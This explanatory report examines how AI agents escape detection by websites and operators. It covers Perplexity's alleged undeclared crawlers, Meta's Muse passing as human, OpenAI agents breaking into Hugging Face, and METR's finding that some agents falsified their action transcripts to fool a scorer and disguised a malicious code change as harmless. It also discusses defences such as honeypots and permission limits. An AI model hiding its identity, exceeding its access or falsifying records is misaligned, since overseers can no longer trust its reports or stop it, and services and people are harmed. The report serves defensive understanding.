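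OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made the new safeguards more urgent but that they were not a direct reaction to it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was also preparing for its Astra model, which is better at hacking.

### Other kinds of incident

In July, Anthropic said that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

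An agent could also do harm with a single action. Suppose an agent sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. No threshold or running total would flag it, and to the police it could look just like a false tip from a person. They could discard it without knowing to tell the agent's developer, who could stop the agent but would not know there was a problem. If detectives believed the tip, they might question an innocent person within days.

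### Limits of the record

People at OpenAI noticed problems in May, June and early July. The main failures before the break-in were in passing on what they knew and deciding to stop. In the example of the false tip, the main problem is that nobody who could link the tip to an agent notices it. Faster paging would help with failures like those at OpenAI but do little for ones like the false tip.

These incidents are too few to show how often either kind occurs. The public knows about them because someone eventually discovered them. The record leaves out harmful actions that nobody traced to an agent and most of those that an alert staff member stopped in the first minute. Warnings may therefore work more or less often than these cases suggest.

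The agents were also unusual in that they all belonged to AI developers, which were training or testing them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and the model behind most of the break-in was never meant for release. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Agents in ordinary products may therefore cause fewer incidents like this, but a small firm that runs an agent is unlikely to have a security team on call to notice an incident.

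Most of the evidence about who noticed what comes from the companies involved. OpenAI had outside security experts check key findings, but under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not review how its staff investigated the incident or how well its safeguards worked. They could examine the agents' reasoning on 11 July, but not why the people on call let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signals.

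## How agents escape notice

In June and July, OpenAI's staff had genuine alerts to respond to. In other cases nobody gets an alert, because the signal that should have caused it is missing or misleading. Four things can go wrong with a signal. Here is how each might look to the clinic that received forty mistaken bookings:

- **Never sent:** The agent books without a header, signature or label, so the clinic's software has nothing to read.
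- **Borrowed:** The agent books through a patient's account, so the clinic sees only the patient. The patient may have lent the account, or someone may have stolen the password.
- **Too faint:** The agent makes one booking at each of forty clinics, and none of them notices anything unusual.
- **False:** The agent makes forty bookings, but its log shows only one.

| Failure | Signals it defeats | What may still work | Who has to cooperate |
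|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | Identifiers, signed requests, labels | Activity footprints | The operator, who decides whether the agent identifies itself |
| Borrowed | Identifiers, signatures, and checks based on an account or internet address | A message to the real account holder | The account holder, who has to read the message and reply |
| Too faint | Activity footprints | Linked identifiers, or records that several services combine | The services that each hold part of the record |
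| False | Logs, labels and unsigned names | A record that someone else made | The other party, who has to keep that record and share it |

Several of these can happen at once. METR reports that one of the agents attacking Hugging Face in July used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to the company's private code, and described the change as something harmless. The AI model METR used to review the agent's actions did not make clear that this was deceptive.

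### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding some of its software from websites (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). Some of Cloudflare's customers had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away from some or all of a site, and had blocked the two names that its software normally gives. They complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages to its users.

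To test Perplexity, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots in their robots.txt files. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers included details of their content. In the same test, ChatGPT's page fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped.

According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared software, requests arrived from software that looked like Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses Perplexity had not listed. Cloudflare estimated that this software made 3–6 million requests a day, compared with 20–25 million under Perplexity's own name. If those estimates are right, 11–23% of Perplexity's requests were undeclared. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added a rule to block the undeclared software.

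Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replies that the 3–6 million requests came from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of that traffic. It also said that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling, in which a bot systematically copies millions of pages. Perplexity said its assistant does not store the pages it fetches or use them to train models.

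The test is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had banned all bots. Perplexity's reply does not mention the new domains, although its argument about user requests could be used to justify obtaining those pages. The test is much weaker evidence about who sent millions of requests to other sites, because it covered only a few answers about a few domains. Cloudflare said it had used machine learning and network signals to recognise the software, but Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had not explained its methods or answered questions.

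Both companies could be partly right. Perplexity may have sometimes used Browserbase to reach pages that had blocked it, in which case some of the disguised requests were its own, even if most came from Browserbase's other customers. Signatures would have helped only if Browserbase had also identified the customer behind each request. Perplexity's signature on its declared requests would not have shown who sent the unsigned ones.

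### Undeclared traffic since 2025

Nobody has a reliable count of undeclared agents, because websites count an agent that hides successfully as a person. The available estimates also include programs that aren't agents. Akamai sees a lot of traffic because it delivers and protects web pages for many companies, and its *AI Pulse* reports that "evasive scrapers" generate nearly three times more traffic than AI bots. But many scrapers are simple programs that copy pages without any AI.

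TollBit (2025), which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, describes "masked web agents", which control browsers that developers rent in the cloud. Publishers cannot tell these agents' visits from human ones. Akamai and TollBit both sell services to websites worried about bots, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem.

A more recent case is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. The digital services consultant Tom Loosemore runs WhenIsBins, a website that gives UK rubbish collection dates. He asked a friend in the US to have Muse look up the dates for the friend's brother. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* that Muse went through the ordinary website as a person would, without identifying itself as an agent, although it could have used either of two channels built for software. This single informal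 test cannot show whether Meta meant to hide Muse or only designed it to use normal web pages.

Amazon objected to the same behaviour. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year and an agent that shops for someone may ignore the adverts.

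In *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Manic (2026) explains that Amazon could not use robots.txt to exclude Muse, because Muse gave no name that Amazon could put in the file. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. Manic also treats the Perplexity ruling as preventing Amazon from using US hacking law. That may go too far, because the ruling concerned an agent that contacts Amazon from the user's own computer, whereas Muse runs on Meta's computers.

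Amazon could still recognise Muse without its cooperation. TechSpot reports that when Muse tries to shop there, a pop-up window appears with a message that Muse is not authorised.

### Agents that look like their users

An agent that works inside a user's browser is harder to recognise. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that Perplexity's Comet appears to request pages from the user's computer, so the requests come from a home internet address. Comet is built on the same code as Chrome and sends Chrome's User-Agent string. If the user has logged in to a shop, the agent is logged in too.

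Agents can also work inside apps on a phone. Loosemore says that in both cases, a service may receive the same cookies, account details and device information as it would from the user. He advises organisations to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human clicked a button.

If a patient has lent their account to an agent, the clinic can phone the patient, who can probably stop the agent, even if the clinic doesn't know that an agent made the bookings. If a thief's agent is using the account, the patient can't stop it but can tell the clinic that the bookings aren't theirs, and the clinic can then lock the account.

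In either case, the clinic has to notice the problem before it calls. A signature from the agent's operator might not help, because a thief could steal the signing key as well. A browser maker could mark its agent's actions, but accurate marks would let websites block its product.

### Falsified records

The July intrusion shows that an operator cannot always trust its own records. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from agents that had used the unauthorised message board. In 96 of them, or about 7%, they found clear evidence that an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so the overall share could be much lower.

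All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had solved their tasks, but it did not make that check. METR found no case in which the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving people.

The 7% is probably an underestimate. METR used an AI model to search the transcripts and later found several cases the model had missed. More skilful falsifications would also be harder to find. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though most of them apparently never succeeded. Some also tried to change existing entries in the record, but METR saw no evidence that this worked during the period it examined, which ended on 13 July.

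The false entries remained detectable partly because the agents openly wrote down what they planned to do, and these plans contradicted the record of their actions. Investigators may not be able to rely on this for long. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

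An independent record, such as a file server's own log, would be a better check, as long as the agents cannot change that too.

### Do signals catch only the honest?

A common objection to identifiers, signatures and labels is that they identify only honest agents. Its premises are that harmful agents will not identify themselves and that websites cannot tell unidentified agents from people. If both are true, websites can use these signals to recognize only the agents that were never a threat.

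The first premise is plausible for agents that people use to commit crimes, because a fraudster has good reason to leave out a label. The second is only partly true. Amazon recognised Muse, and Cloudflare says its software identified a bot as the source of all the undeclared traffic it attributed to Perplexity. None of that traffic passed Cloudflare's challenges, which are tests meant to distinguish people from software. But TollBit reports that some cloud browsers can evade detection and solve such tests, and an agent in the user's own browser may never encounter one.

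A website that cannot recognise harmful agents can still restrict all unidentified visitors, but these include nearly all of its human visitors. If 1% of a site's unidentified visitors were agents and 1% of those agents were harmful, refusing all unidentified visitors would turn away 9,900 people and 99 harmless agents for every harmful one. A challenge is less drastic because people can complete it and carry on, though it still takes their time. Perplexity warns that such measures could create a "two-tiered internet", in which people's access depends on whether a few infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

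Refusing unidentified visitors works much better where no humans visit. WhenIsBins has an API, which lets programs use the service directly. Loosemore can assume that no human uses it, so he could require a signature there without inconveniencing anyone. Companies could do the same on an internal network where they run every agent. But on the public web, an agent blocked from the API can use the website instead.

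The objection also wrongly treats harmful agents and dishonest agents as the same thing. The agent that booked forty slots at the clinic identified itself correctly, and the one that ordered eleven pallets of paint was following its instructions as it understood them. Even if every criminal avoids the signals, the signals can still help with accidents like these.

However, honest developers have to keep using the signals, and Chen and colleagues found that websites often refuse agents that give their names. A developer whose customers complain about failed errands may stop giving its agent's name.

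Websites could instead reward agents for identifying themselves. WhenIsBins invites agents to ask their users whether the bins were emptied, and to offer to report a missed collection to the council. These features are available only through the API. Loosemore (2026), in *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them*, says he has no idea whether this will work, but other sites could easily copy it. A shop, for example, could offer agents faster searches or exact stock levels through a channel that requires a signature.

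### Decoy systems

Some signals do not depend on the agent's cooperation. One is an activity footprint, although an agent that works slowly enough can stay below the alert threshold. Another is a decoy, often called a honeypot, which is a file, account or computer that looks useful but has no legitimate purpose, so any access to it is worth investigating.

Decoys can therefore produce very few false alarms. In the earlier example, the company's agents perform a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. If one in ten harmful actions touched a decoy and someone opened a decoy by accident once a week, the security team would get about eight alerts a week, seven of them real. That is one false alarm a week, compared with about 10,000 a day from the company's ordinary monitoring software. But the decoys would miss nine out of ten harmful actions, so they could only supplement other monitoring.

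Cloudflare's new domains worked in a similar way. Few people knew they existed, so they received little ordinary traffic that could be mistaken for Perplexity's. Cloudflare prompted the visits itself by asking Perplexity about the domains, so they were not pure decoys.

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer Ozyrus, proposes decoys as an early warning of agents that operate outside anyone's control. The decoys would offer things that such an agent might want but that people and businesses would find almost useless. Some would be obvious and others well hidden, so that activity in the hidden ones would suggest a more capable agent. Ozyrus wants people to set them up while such agents are still rare, to learn what normal activity looks like.

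The essay also raises objections. A very capable agent might recognise the decoys or have better ways to get what it wants, and the people who receive the alert might respond too late. Ozyrus replies that less capable agents are dangerous too, and that agents that suspect decoys will have to spend effort avoiding them.

Readers of the essay added that public discussion of decoys could end up in the training data for future models. One suggestion was to publish how often decoys are accessed, but not where they are or how they work. This seems sensible, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the decoys were any good.

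These are reasons to try decoys, but they don't show that decoys catch agents. A more basic limitation is that decoys detect only agents that go where they should not. The clinic's agent took all forty slots by using the booking page as intended, so it would not have touched a decoy patient record or hidden server.

### Know Your Agent

If a service cannot find out who or what is making a request, it can still limit what the request does. This is the main idea behind *Know Your Agent*, the briefing that Loosemore wrote for senior leaders in August 2026. When an agent identifies itself, the service would make three checks:

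1. **Who sent the request?** The service checks the operator's signature and refuses an agent that has none.
2. **What did the person allow?** The agent carries a permission from its user, which must cover this exact action and still be valid.
3. **Is the action within the service's own limits?** These could include a spending cap, a list of allowed actions, and a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible.

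If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can see what the agent did in their name and challenge it. If the request fails, the service refuses it and gives a reason.

An agent that works in a patient's browser carries no signature or permission that the clinic could check. The clinic's own limits would still apply, because they would cover every booking regardless of who made it:

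| Limit | Effect on the forty bookings | Cost to ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two open appointments per patient | The agent gets two slots instead of forty | Someone with several conditions has to phone |
| Confirmation by text message before a third appointment | The agent has to wait for the patient | An extra step, and a barrier for people without a mobile phone |
| A receipt for each booking | The patient may notice the mistake and cancel | More messages to read |
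| Free cancellation until the day before | The patient can give back the unwanted slots | Other patients may not get those slots in time |

These burdens fall on everyone, including people who have never used an agent, because the clinic cannot tell whom to exempt. Their size depends on where the clinic sets its limits. Suppose it takes 1,000 online bookings a week and a patient needs 30 seconds to confirm one. Confirming every booking would take patients more than eight hours a week in total. If only 50 of those bookings were for a patient's third or later appointment, confirming just those would take 25 minutes.

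Patients will probably also pay more attention to rare confirmations. If they had to confirm every appointment, they might soon do so out of habit, as users of coding agents often do. The confirmation has to reach the patient. If it appears in the browser the agent is operating, the agent may answer it.

Limits on actions preserve more privacy than identifiers do. A journalist comparing a shop's prices could remain anonymous, because looking at a price does not commit the shop to anything. Someone who wanted to buy 500 of the same item would face a check whether or not they used an agent. But a person could get around a limit on each account by opening many accounts, so a service might also need to limit the total across all accounts.

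Early payment schemes show how a signed instruction could be combined with a tightly restricted way to pay, but Loosemore doesn't know whether the same approach would suit benefits, health care or housing. By October he was calling the process in the briefing "idealised", because it begins with a service that can detect an agent. In September he had hoped that services and disguised agents could avoid an arms race, which he thought citizens and consumers were bound to lose, but he later came to think that the race had already begun.

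His limits also wouldn't help much when each request is legitimate but there are too many. The briefing mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting by themselves. A limit of one objection per property would not have reduced the number if each owner had filed only one, and the municipality could hardly refuse to hear them.
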